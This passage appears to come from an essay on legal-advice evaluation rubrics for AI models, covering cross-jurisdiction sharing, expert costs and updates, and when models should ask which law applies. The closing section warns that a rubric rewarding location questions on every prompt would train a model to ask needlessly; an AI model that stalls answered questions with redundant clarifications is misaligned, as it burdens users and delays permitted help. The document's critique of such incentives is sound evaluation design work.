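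Their design also suggests what to share. The six cases in each group share one 100-point rubric, although their files and correct conclusions differ. Two experts built each rubric, and one of them tested it on all six cases. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. The compliance checks cover invented data, firm conclusions from insufficient information, decisions outside the agent's role, and guaranteed returns. Most of these would be faults in any country.

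A similar rubric could be shared across jurisdictions, with local experts adding the rules, deadlines and advice duties. The facts of each question, the standards for asking, and the portable criteria would need writing only once, apart from translation and small adjustments. It is unclear how much this would save. In *LexRubric*, 34% of criteria fall outside legal accuracy and reasoning, but some of those are still specific to one jurisdiction. For example, one "completeness" criterion requires the answer to mention offenses under Article 140 or Article 213 of China's Criminal Law.

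Sharing a third of the work would save about $560,000. Each new jurisdiction would still cost $59,000, because most of the work is local.

Rubrics also need updating as the law changes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law that accounts for changes over time, notes that repeating its method elsewhere requires the text of statutes as they stood on each date and dated court decisions. If legal changes affected 5% of the 10,000 tasks each year, paying one expert $59 to revise each affected task would cost about $30,000 a year. Finding those tasks could be harder than revising them unless every local criterion lists its source and date.

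These sums are small for a large developer. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.77 million in half a day. Finding enough experts may be harder than paying them, since 500 tasks with three experts each require 1,500 pieces of work in every jurisdiction. That is manageable in Germany, but much harder in a small country with few tax lawyers.

### When models ask too often

Asking for the location helps some tenants but annoys those who have already named the city. Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions could particularly burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the institutional terms. "Which city is the home in?" is easier to answer than "Which jurisdiction governs your lease?" Long answers that compare several countries make the reader search for the relevant part.

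Some users will also leave without replying. Suppose, as in the home-office example, that an answer under the right law is worth 0.9 and one under the wrong law 0.1, and that the value is 0 if the user leaves. If 40% of users need American law, asking is better than assuming American law as long as fewer than 53% leave. If 90% need it, asking is better only if fewer than 9% leave.

The model can avoid much of this trade-off by first giving an answer labeled with its jurisdiction, then asking which jurisdiction the user needs. Suppose 90% of users need American law, 20% never reply to the question, and an answer labeled as American law has a value of 0.3 to a user who needs another country's law.

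| Behavior | Average value |
|---|---|
| Assumes American law | 0.82 |
| Asks before answering | 0.72 |
| Gives a labeled American answer, then asks | 0.89 |

The advantage would shrink if the first answer were long or if users stopped reading before the question. It also depends on the rubric. A criterion that gives five points for asking about location on every prompt would teach the model to ask even when the user has already stated it. The rubric could instead award those points only when the location matters and is missing, and deduct points for asking when the user has already given it. That would reward useful questions without teaching the model to ask every time.
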